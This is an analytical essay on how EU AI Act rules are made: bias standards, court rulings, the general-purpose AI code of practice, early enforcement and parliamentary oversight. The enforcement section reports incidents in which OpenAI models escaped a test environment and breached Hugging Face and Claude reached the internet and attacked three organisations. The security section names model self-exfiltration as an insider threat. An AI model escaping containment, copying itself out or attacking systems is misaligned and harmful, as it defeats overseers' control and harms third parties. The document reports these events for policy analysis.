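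A standard on bias therefore has to set a measure, a tolerable gap and the groups to compare, or leave these choices to each provider. Under the checklist that the Commission uses to review standards, the text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests, which favours naming a measure and a limit. But a standard should also not interpret the law, and a limit on the gap between men and women comes close to interpreting what the Act means by discrimination. Lewis and colleagues note that standards bodies usually avoid the problem by dealing with rights and ethics only in non-binding reports. If JTC 21 does the same here, the maker of the CV tool will choose the measure itself and will have a reason to choose one on which its tool does well.

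### What the courts have decided

In the leading case, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite and swelled, and the building cracked. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such material. The Court held that it could interpret the standard even though a private body had written it, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It relied on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, monitoring the work and checking the result.

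The Court also held that the presumption didn't bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the rock was good enough under the sales contract. By analogy, a company that follows a bias standard would probably still have to defend itself if a rejected applicant sued it under equality law, since the AI Act's presumption concerns only that Act.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, on toys and on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which get part of their income from selling standards. The Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. ISO and IEC have since brought a case (T-631/24) over access to standards.

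The Commission reads the 2024 judgment narrowly, holding that a standard becomes law only when it is cited, so the ruling gives nobody a right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. This is a natural reading, since the judgment concerned finished standards. On this reading, anyone should have been able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026, but a draft on bias is open only during the enquiry, when the main choices may already have been made.

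A much older ruling, *Meroni* (9/56, 1958), limits what the EU may delegate to outside bodies. An Italian steel company challenged its bill from a scheme that spread the cost of imported scrap metal among steelmakers. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private-law bodies run the scheme. The Court annulled the High Authority's decision. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly review their use against objective criteria, but not a discretion wide enough to amount to making policy.

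The Court relaxed this limit in 2014, when it accepted that ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, could ban certain trades in an emergency under narrowly defined conditions (C-270/12). ESMA is a public agency that the legislature created, so the ruling is of limited help to private associations.

Whether *Meroni* applies to harmonised standards is unsettled. Formally, the Commission delegates nothing, because CEN and CENELEC take no binding decisions and only the Commission can give a standard legal effect. This argument works for a standard on logging, where the Commission can compare the text with a fairly precise article. It works less well for bias, because Article 10 tells providers to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination but sets no measure or limit, so the Commission has few objective criteria for reviewing JTC 21's choice of either. A court that looked at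 who really made that choice could find the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids.

### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that they shouldn't, at least not under the present rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a related argument in *Regulating AI Agents*, warning that industry's part in writing standards, together with the discretion the Act leaves to providers, could weaken the limits on AI systems that act with little supervision. In answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) conceded that adding fundamental rights to a product safety law might look like a new challenge, and pointed out that it had told CEN and CENELEC, in its request for standards, to gather expertise on those rights.

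Standards are voluntary in law, as defenders of the system point out, and a large company with its own researchers may well prefer its own test for bias. But the Act makes standards harder to decline for some products. Under Article 43, the maker of a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, may check its own compliance only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it needs an outside testing body. Makers of CV tools check their own compliance either way, so they are freer to decline the standards.

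The Commission's review is a better safeguard, and there is evidence it works. Officials rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and found serious faults in the drafts in February 2025. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers. But the Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It can refuse a bias standard that ignores women, but it would struggle to refuse one that allows a gap of ten percentage points when officials would have preferred five.

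After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it believes the standard falls short of the law. The Commission, which approved the standard, then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Courts can interpret a cited standard and review the Commission decision to cite it, but it is hard to get a case before them. If the CV tool rejected a suitable woman, she would have to find out that software had rejected her, obtain its error rates and persuade a national judge to refer a question about the standard to the EU Court of Justice. Companies and trade associations have the money and information for such a case, but they would usually complain that a standard is too strict. National authorities are a more realistic check, because Article 82 lets them require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's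 health, safety or rights.

The criticism therefore matters more for some standards than for others. Few people have a stake in the format of a log file, and engineers are the right people to settle it. But a limit on how many more suitable women than suitable men a tool may reject is a political decision. The people who make it are unelected, and neither the Commission's review nor the courts make up for that.

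### Common specifications as the fallback

The Commission could make such a decision itself by adopting common specifications. Article 41 allows this only if the standards bodies have failed to deliver what the Commission requested and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. Standards that do not adequately address fundamental rights count as a failure to deliver.

CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, so the first condition looks met for most of the ten areas. The second is harder to meet, because the Commission can hardly claim to expect no standard within a reasonable period while drafts are out for comment, though the word "reasonable" leaves it some room if the high-risk rules are about to start. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance to fill the gaps, but would reconsider if the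 finished standards proved inadequate.

The Commission's reluctance to adopt common specifications is understandable, because it has far fewer technical experts than the industry. The legislature also designed the specifications as a stopgap, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard covering the same ground. Guidance is quicker to issue, but it gives companies no presumption of conformity.

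For a standard on bias, however, common specifications have advantages that matter more than speed. The Commission must consult an advisory forum that includes civil society, member states can vote the draft down, and the Official Journal publishes the full text free of charge. If JTC 21 delivers a bias standard that avoids the hard choices, the Commission could refuse to cite it and write the rule itself, on the ground that the standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. But it would have to reject a text whose drafting its own officials had followed for years, perhaps only months before the high-risk rules start to apply.

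## How were the codes of practice written, and what do they do?

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI models between October 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The code serves in place of the missing standards for these models and describes in far more detail than the AI Act what developers of the most advanced ones should do. A second code, on marking AI-generated content, followed in 2026.

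### How the experts wrote the code for general-purpose models

The Act required a code by 2 May 2025. The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024 and held the opening plenary online on 30 September. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including model providers, companies that build on their models, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics. They split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means and managing it inside a company.

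The AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to lead the groups and write the text. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing, but they didn't vote on the wording.

The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and participants had two to four weeks to comment on each. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs admitted that they had lacked the time for detailed proposals. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page from the picture agency association CEPIC, reproduces the AI Office's closing message, which gives totals of more than 1,400 stakeholders and over 1,600 responses to the three drafts. That is little more than one response per stakeholder,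 so many probably commented on one draft or none.

The chairs also met model providers in separate workshops because, according to the Commission, the code is mainly addressed to them. The first took place on 23 October 2024, and the chairs planned a fourth for late March 2025. The Commission's description of the process mentions no similar workshops for rightsholders or civil society. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, and the European Parliament invited the chairs to a meeting in December 2024.

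The AI Office published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. This left providers 23 days to decide whether to sign and to prepare for the duties that started on 2 August.

### What a signatory has to do

The final code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form about its model, and under the copyright chapter, it adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both chapters cover duties that apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third and longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

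Suppose a company is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, it would take these steps:

1. It writes a framework that explains how it assesses risks and what level of risk it accepts. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the company's final approval.
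2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Large-scale cyberattacks are on a list that every signatory must consider.
3. It tests the model, works out how an attacker might use it and estimates the risk.
4. It compares the estimate with its own criteria. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.
5. It reports its measures and results to the AI Office, monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

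The fourth step leaves the company the most freedom. The code lets the company decide how likely a disastrous cyberattack may be before a model is too dangerous to release, and the company has to justify that limit to the AI Office. The standard on bias raises a similar political choice for recruitment software, but under the code each company can choose differently.

The experts were more specific about security. A signatory has to protect its model against, among others, a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It also has to guard against insiders, which in the code include an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems.

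Much of the rest depends on the phrase "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, beyond what most providers already do. The required effort therefore rises as research advances, without anyone amending the code. But the company and the AI Office may disagree about where that forefront is.

### What changed between the drafts

| Point | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
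|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every provider must assess | Six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | The first four | The same four |
| Outside evaluators | A measure on independent expert assessment, with little detail | Required, with exceptions | Required, with two exceptions and rules on access |
| Whistleblowers | A separate measure | Less protection | No separate commitment |
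| Performance indicators | Planned for later drafts | Dropped | None |

The list of risks became shorter, but the final text still mentions the two that were removed. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces that text, includes automated AI research among the capabilities that can create a systemic risk. Discrimination became one of many examples that a provider must draw on when it looks for further risks.

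The first draft required providers to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final code removed it from the list, and providers now check each further risk against three criteria: it must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. A provider can argue that discrimination fails the first criterion because weaker models also produce discriminatory results. The chairs had a reasonable basis for the change, since they took that criterion from the Act's definition of systemic risk. But the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that deserve attention, so the Act didn't require them to remove discrimination from the list.

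The rules on outside evaluators became stricter. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models unless the model is comparably safe to one that has already passed, or the signatory has made reasonable efforts and found nobody suitable. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

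Under the first exception, a model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the safe comparison, even though nobody had assessed it under the code. A company whose new model is about as capable as its old one may therefore need no outside evaluator.

### Did American companies weaken the code?

Corporate Europe Observatory, the group that complained about secrecy in standard-setting, argued in April 2025 that large, mostly American technology companies had privileged access to the drafting and used it to weaken the text. The evidence that the text became weaker is better than the evidence that the companies caused this.

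The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, judged that the third draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards of the first, citing its narrower range of risks and reduced protection of whistleblowers. It also noted that the draft drew largely on what companies were already doing. Lexis+ described the same draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to expected results, with the performance indicators removed. Those indicators would have given the AI Office something concrete to check.

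But the Ada Lovelace Institute also welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Outside evaluations take time and money and require companies to reveal some of their secrets, so it seems unlikely that the companies dictated a text that requires them. Every version required providers to assess the risk of loss of control, and the final code also requires them to look for risks to fundamental rights, which the third draft had treated more as optional.

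The second part of the claim is harder to test because the drafts don't record whose comments led to which change. The workshops gave providers more time with the chairs than other participants had, which probably had some effect. But pressure also came from European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, which publicly asked the EU in July 2025 to pause parts of the Act. And Meta refused to sign the code, though it presumably would have signed a text that suited American companies in general.

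When the code came out, the chairs of its safety chapter wrote that the work had required "difficult trade-offs" and had run into legal constraints, and they called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They had drafted it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. That explains some of the detail, since rules that a few very large developers can manage may be too much for a hundred smaller ones. The chairs warned that the 10^25 compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better test.

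The Commission has described the process as inclusive and transparent, with the AI Office documenting the discussions. That is fair for the three public drafts, which outsiders could compare line by line, but less so for the provider workshops. The process was still more open than the work of JTC 21, whose drafts outsiders see only during the enquiry.

### What signing is worth

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission and the AI Board assessed the code as an adequate way for signatories to show compliance.

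Unlike a cited standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity. Its list of objectives states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so a company could in theory carry out every commitment and still break the Act.

In practice that would be awkward for the Commission, which would have to explain why a text it had called adequate was not enough. Signing has other advantages. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, and the AI Office promised leniency during the first year to signatories that were still implementing their commitments.

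Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself. The Commission can fine a signatory only for breaching a duty in the Act, such as the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. But a company that ignores its commitments loses its best evidence of compliance, and it has already told the Commission in writing which measures it considers appropriate.

### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small European developers, for whom the safety chapter is probably irrelevant.

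Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

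Refusing to sign carries no fine. The costs are indirect:

- The provider has to find another adequate way to show compliance. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested comparing the company's measures with those in the code and explaining the gaps.
- The provider can expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Commission knows less about how it works.
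- It has no code commitments that could reduce a fine.
- It has no part in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up to apply the code consistently and which the AI Office chairs.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it can become the standard by which all developers are judged. Meta rejected the code but may still have to explain to the Commission how its own measures compare with it. A smaller developer would usually find it cheaper to sign, which is why ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the code the default way to comply. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, took part in the drafting, so it had a stake in the code's success.

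### Why the Commission can no longer approve a code

Until the 2026 amendment, the Commission could both assess a code's adequacy and give it "general validity" by implementing act, after a vote in the committee of member states. The Commission never used this second power, although LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reported in July 2025 that formal adoption would follow the assessment.

The legislature explains in recital 41 of the amendment that it removed the power because the Commission should set uniform conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary. It argues that codes have so little legal effect that approving them doesn't require an implementing act.

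This argument is partly circular, since approval was one of the few ways to give a code more effect. It is uncertain how much more, because the Act never defined "general validity". EU data protection law uses the same phrase for codes of conduct, which companies remain free not to join. An approved code would probably not have bound Meta, but courts and national authorities would have found it harder to disregard.

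The Commission now assesses a code, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. It must also keep monitoring whether the code achieves its aims. The AI Board can advise against a code, but member states no longer have the vote they would have had on approving it.

The Commission can still replace either code with common rules if it finds the code inadequate, and those rules would also bind companies that never signed.

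The Commission can impose binding rules if it finds a code inadequate, but it can't extend an adequate code to companies that reject it. To bind Meta to the substance of the current code this way, the Commission would first have to declare the code inadequate, though it praised the text in 2025. The legislature could also turn the code's main commitments into law. The safety chapter would need updating in any case, and its chairs recommended a review about every two years.

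### The first four months of enforcement

Two serious incidents were already public when the Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

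| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late August | First formal requests for information, to some developers of the most advanced models. Separate copyright questions go to more than 30 companies |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson says that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall models |
| October | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents |
| November | It asks both companies for more detail |
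| Early December | It is still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

The August requests follow the safety chapter closely. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. The code contains specific commitments on each of these subjects, while the Act contains only a general duty. The Commission seems to be using the code as a checklist, as one would expect given that it has few other detailed texts to work from.

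The Commission didn't write to every provider in August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the providers that received letters, so it is impossible to tell whether companies that refused the code got more questions.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Only 22 companies have signed any part of the code, so at least nine of the recipients have not signed it. The Commission is also prepared to question small developers, at least about simple duties where a missing document is easy to spot.

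Signing a code of practice has not protected OpenAI or Anthropic from scrutiny. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office sent them requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk notes that in November the office asked them, among other things, about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A company that doesn't answer can be fined for that alone.

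A Commission spokesperson said the Commission has "only sent requests for information" so far (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not announced a formal finding against any provider.

#### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

A formal case would probably depend on this question, and lawyers disagree about it. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies could argue that the incidents happened during tests and so fall outside the law. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

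Article 55 gives the Commission a good reply, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. For "development" to mean anything, the duty must cover some of what happens inside the laboratory, at least once the provider has a model with systemic risk on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

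The code partly helps the Commission here. Signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They also agreed to review their framework after serious incidents or near misses that suggest unacceptable risk, and loss of control is one of the four risks they must assess. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore find it difficult to argue that they weren't expected to consider escapes during testing. But the code can't extend the Act, so if a court decided that the exclusion covers these tests, the companies couldn't be fined for breaking these commitments. Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act would then look partly justified.

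#### Who interprets the code?

The Commission has begun to publish studies on how to interpret the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) covers Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It considers the commitment's wording, context and purpose, as lawyers do with legislation, and also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It then gives providers a detailed checklist covering four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and independently checking that the arrangements work.

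A company's compliance officer may well use that checklist more than the Act. Article 55 does not mention these four responsibilities. The experts put them in the code, and the study explains what the experts meant. No elected body voted on the code or the study. The study has no legal force, and a provider can organise itself differently, but it would be sensible to record why.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can check what companies tell it. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups and researchers argue that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The chairs had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the whole Act. The legislature responded in the 2026 preamble by telling the Commission to provide adequate staff and money, but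 it gave no figure.

### The code on AI-generated content

The second code helps companies meet the Act's duties on marking and labelling, which began to apply in August 2026. Independent experts again led the work, which started in November 2025 and took about seven months. One working group dealt with providers, whose systems must add machine-readable marks to generated text, images, audio and video. The other dealt with organisations that use such systems and must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

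By 31 July 2026, more than 180 organisations had signed, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That is over eight times as many as signed the first code, probably mainly because the labelling duties apply to far more organisations. A publisher or advertising agency that has never trained a model, for example, may have to label a deepfake. The commitments are also much cheaper to carry out than an assessment of systemic risk.

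The two codes have the same legal effect, but different bodies enforce the rules they cover. For general-purpose models, the Commission judges whether the code is adequate and then enforces the Act. For AI-generated content, national authorities handle most cases, and they may disagree about whether a particular watermark is good enough. A newspaper group that publishes in ten countries could follow the code everywhere and still face an objection in one of them. If such disagreements showed that the code was inadequate, the Commission could replace it with common rules that bind both the authorities and the publisher.

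## How well do the Parliament and the Council watch over this rule-making?

Across all EU law, Parliament has vetoed about one in a hundred of the delegated acts it has received since 2009, and member-state committees reject implementing acts even more rarely. Under the AI Act, Parliament has had no delegated act to veto yet, and it can't veto guidelines, standards or codes. It has influenced the rules mainly by amending the Act itself in 2026, and perhaps also by complaining about drafts.

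### How often the EU's checks block a draft

Parliament and the Council gained vetoes over some Commission measures in 2006 and over delegated acts in 2009. LSE's *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (2016) presents these rights as an answer to complaints about the EU's "democratic deficit". *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking* (Kaeding, 2017) reports that, of 545 delegated acts up to April 2017, Parliament vetoed six and the Council two. Another 11 objections failed in Parliament's plenary and 16 in its committees, so its members formally considered objecting to 33 acts, or 6%.

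According to its activity report for 2019 to 2024, the European Parliament received 166 delegated acts in its 2009–2014 term, 646 in 2014–2019 and 901 in 2019–2024, and it vetoed 16 of the 1,713. About ten of those vetoes came after Kaeding's study, among some 1,170 further acts, so the veto rate stayed near 1% while the number of acts grew.

| Check | Period | Drafts or acts examined | Blocked |
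|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's veto over delegated acts | December 2009 to May 2024 | 1,713 | 16 |
| The Council's veto over delegated acts | December 2009 to April 2017 | 545 | 2 |
| Committee votes, mostly on implementing acts | 2023 | 2,039 | 1 |
| Appeal committee | 2023 | 22 | 0 |

The European Commission's *On the working of committees in 2023* (2024) records only one negative vote that year, on labels for two new food ingredients, and the Commission withdrew that draft. In 31 cases the states reached no qualified majority for or against. The Commission took 22 drafts to the appeal committee, which also failed to reach a majority on any of them. The Commission then adopted all 22. All but one came from its health and food safety department, and none came from the department responsible for AI.

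Parliament can object to an implementing act but cannot veto it. It objected 50 times between 2019 and 2024. In July 2025 it objected to an act under the EU's deforestation law by 373 votes to 289, but could only call on the Commission to repeal it, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to repeal its implementing act*. In 2026 it opposed renewing a permit for genetically modified maize by 460 votes to 189 (votes listed in HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)*), but the Commission had already renewed the permit on 29 June. Those 460 votes would have been more than enough to veto a delegated act.

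Parliament and the Council often argue over which kind of act a new law should use. Parliament says the Council and the Commission favoured implementing acts in several difficult negotiations where it thought delegated acts were the right instrument. Under the AI Act, Parliament has a veto over changes to the high-risk list but not over the rules for sandboxes or for investigating model providers.

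### What a low veto rate can show

Suppose the Commission plans 100 delegated acts, and a majority in Parliament would dislike ten of them. If officials notice the opposition and rewrite nine, Parliament vetoes one. If nobody rewrites anything and members overlook nine, Parliament also vetoes one. The veto rate is 1% in both cases, although Parliament gets its way on ten acts in the first and on only one in the second. The rate would also be 1% if Parliament had disliked only one of the original drafts and vetoed it.

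Many drafts probably are uncontroversial. In Kaeding's data, 31% of delegated acts concerned financial matters and 17% agriculture, and most were technical.

Kaeding himself stresses the rewriting of drafts. The Commission dislikes open conflict with Parliament, so a few determined members can win changes informally, and officials learn to anticipate objections, which he calls "latent control". This is plausible, but his figures can't confirm it, because inattention would produce the same low count. The Council used its veto less than Parliament did, though Kaeding had expected the opposite because 27 governments can organise a vote more easily than hundreds of members can. One likely reason is that national experts advise on delegated acts before adoption, so governments can settle their objections early.

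The Commission does change its drafts, as it did with its rules on low-carbon hydrogen between spring and July 2025. MEPs still criticised the revised rules, and Parliament extended the two-month objection period until November to allow a plenary vote (Agence Europe's *Several ECR MEPs reject delegated act on low carbon hydrogen*). To measure how much Parliament and the Council influence drafts without formally objecting, one would need to know why officials changed each draft, and the Commission doesn't systematically record that.

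There is also evidence of inattention. Parliament received about 15 delegated acts a month between 2019 and 2024. A member who wants to stop one has a small staff and only a few months to understand a technical text, persuade a committee and then win an absolute majority. Kaeding argues that members therefore depend on interest groups that have followed the subject for years and can supply a ready-made case.

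In 36 cases between 2019 and 2024, Parliament declared before its time to object had run out that it wouldn't oppose a delegated act, often because the Commission had adopted the act late. The European Parliament's *Делегирани актове* (2024), from the Bulgarian edition of the plenary record for 22 April 2024, records a case in which a committee had recommended not opposing an act. The recommendation would count as approved unless a political group or enough members objected within 24 hours.

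The AI Act's delegated acts on overlapping product laws are due by August 2027. If the Commission is late again, manufacturers will want the rules quickly, and Parliament could come under pressure to shorten its review.

Members of the Parliament do pay attention when an act is politically prominent. In 2022 the plenary debated vetoing an act that let some gas and nuclear projects count as green investments, but the objection failed by 278 votes to 328. In October 2026 it rejected a motion on carbon farming rules, apparently an objection, by 407 votes to 199, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Roll-Call Votes in the European Parliament* (2026). This record is consistent with a Parliament that examines a few acts closely and lets most others pass.

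### Police patrols and fire alarms

Letting most acts pass may be sensible. In 1984, the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways a legislature can supervise officials. In a "police patrol", the legislature itself inspects a sample of their decisions for problems. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the information and legal means to complain, and steps in when they do. They argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight only because observers were looking for patrols. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time and effort, and direct their time to the decisions that voters care about.

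The method depends on the people affected noticing a decision in time and having someone to complain to. Organised businesses usually meet both conditions. In July 2026 Parliament vetoed an act that would have classed soybean oil as a biofuel ingredient with a high risk of pushing farming onto new land. The vote was 388 to 248, 27 more than the objection needed (European Parliament, *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution of high indirect land-use*). Farmers, seed companies, biodiesel producers and commodity traders welcomed the veto (Seed World, *European Parliament Rejects Soybean Oil ILUC Label*). That doesn't prove they caused it, but these are the kinds of groups that follow such acts from the first draft.

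Parliament vetoes rules on behalf of others besides industry, and consumer groups and members with an interest in health can evidently alert it to problems too. In 2016 it rejected rules on baby food because they allowed too much sugar. It has twice vetoed a definition of the engineered nanomaterials used in food, most recently in April 2024, by 388 votes to 188 (Parltrack's *Definition of 'engineered nanomaterials'* (2024)).

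### Who would raise the alarm about the AI Act?

Model developers are in the best position to follow most of the Act's later texts. They had their own workshops with the chairs of the code of practice, and they can pay people to read every draft. Campaign groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, Corporate Europe Observatory and the Future of Life Institute also follow the drafts closely.

The Parliament and the Council can only complain about what they can see. In 2023 the Commission published 73 draft implementing acts for public comment and adopted 1,916, so most drafts never went through a public consultation. It has been more open about AI, consulting on its drafts about sandboxes, model evaluations and AI Office proceedings. But JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards, invites public comment only late in the process.

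Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, is weakest for the people whom the high-risk rules are meant to protect. Under the AI Act, employers don't have to tell job applicants about CV-sorting tools until December 2027, and by then JTC 21, the committee writing the standard, should have decided how to measure bias. A rejected applicant could complain to a national authority, but her complaint would concern one product, and nobody has to pass it on to Parliament or JTC 21. For these rules, somebody has to look for problems without waiting for complaints.

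### What Parliament has done about the AI Act

In autumn 2024, Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties set up a joint working group to follow the Act's implementation. Its co-chairs are Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. The group is the closest thing Parliament has to routine monitoring of this rule-making. It can question officials and invite guests, but it cannot block a text.

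Members of Parliament intervened most visibly over the third draft of the code for general-purpose models, which weakened the provisions on fundamental rights. In March 2025, Benifei and other members who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, arguing that a code must not reinterpret and narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed on. The final code was stricter on fundamental rights. The letter may have helped, but campaign groups had made the same complaint, and the code's chairs didn't publish a reason for the change.

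Members have also sent the Commission written questions about the code. The treaty obliges the Commission to answer, but an answer doesn't commit it to change anything. By November 2026, two members had joined the open letter calling for full enforcement, which Parliament could have demanded in a resolution.

Parliament's right to send experts to the Commission's meetings has hardly mattered so far, because it applies to delegated acts and the Commission hasn't adopted any. It will become useful once national experts start to discuss which duties a medical device maker can skip. Parliament has no such right in the AI Board, where member states discuss guidelines and codes. The Commission must also send Parliament the results of its yearly review of the high-risk list and the banned practices, so the working group has a set time each year to ask why a use is missing.

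The Digital Omnibus was a more effective check than any of these. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). The final law included the position's fixed dates for the high-risk rules and its ban on non-consensual sexual images. But Parliament had this chance only because the Commission had proposed a postponement, and there may not be a bill to amend the next time Parliament needs one.

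### What can the advisory bodies do?

Under the definition of accountability Rost uses, somebody must be able to see what a decision-maker does, demand a justification, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. The Act's three advisory bodies can do the first two to some extent but not the third.

The AI Board of member-state representatives sees most drafts early, though the Commission doesn't need its agreement. Until now the chair has come from the country holding the Council presidency, which rotates every six months. Uuk reports that on 18 November 2026 the Board endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term, starting with the next meeting in March. A longer term should make it easier to follow up on a text that takes a year to write. Board members answer to their governments, so a national parliament can question its minister about the Board's work, but the European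 Parliament can't hold a member to account.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Scientific Panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel's alerts about dangerous models go to the AI Office, so they help the Commission supervise companies and aren't designed to help Parliament supervise the Commission. The Commission also appoints the panel's members, which is a reason not to treat the panel as a check on the Commission, though it needn't make the experts timid.

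The Advisory Forum is the only one of the three that gives civil society and businesses formal seats. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, it adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company, represents commercial ones. By then the Commission had published both codes and four sets of guidelines, so the Forum could not shape them under its own rules.

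The Forum may be more useful on the next texts. Its members discussed taking up AI companions or AI agents. Companion chatbots may need a new area in the high-risk list, and only the legislature can add one. An opinion from the Forum could alert Parliament to the gap, though Parliament would be free to ignore it. The Forum could also ask the Commission to justify the limits in a bias standard.

### Who can go to court?

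A court can annul a binding act, which the advisory bodies can't do. But access to the court depends on the instrument and on who is complaining.

| Text | Parliament, the Council or a member state | A company | A rejected job applicant or a campaign group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated or implementing act | Can sue within two months without showing any personal interest | Can sue directly only if the act directly affects it without further measures, or can dispute the act in a national case | In practice, only through a national case that depends on the act |
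| Guidelines | Can sue only if the text creates new obligations | Can ask a national court to refer a question about validity | The same, if the guidelines matter to the case |
| Harmonised standard | Can challenge the Commission's decision to cite it | Can try to challenge that decision, or dispute it in a national case | Can raise it in a national case |
| Code of practice | Can't sue over a voluntary text, and the Commission's finding that it is adequate may not be open to challenge | The same | The same |
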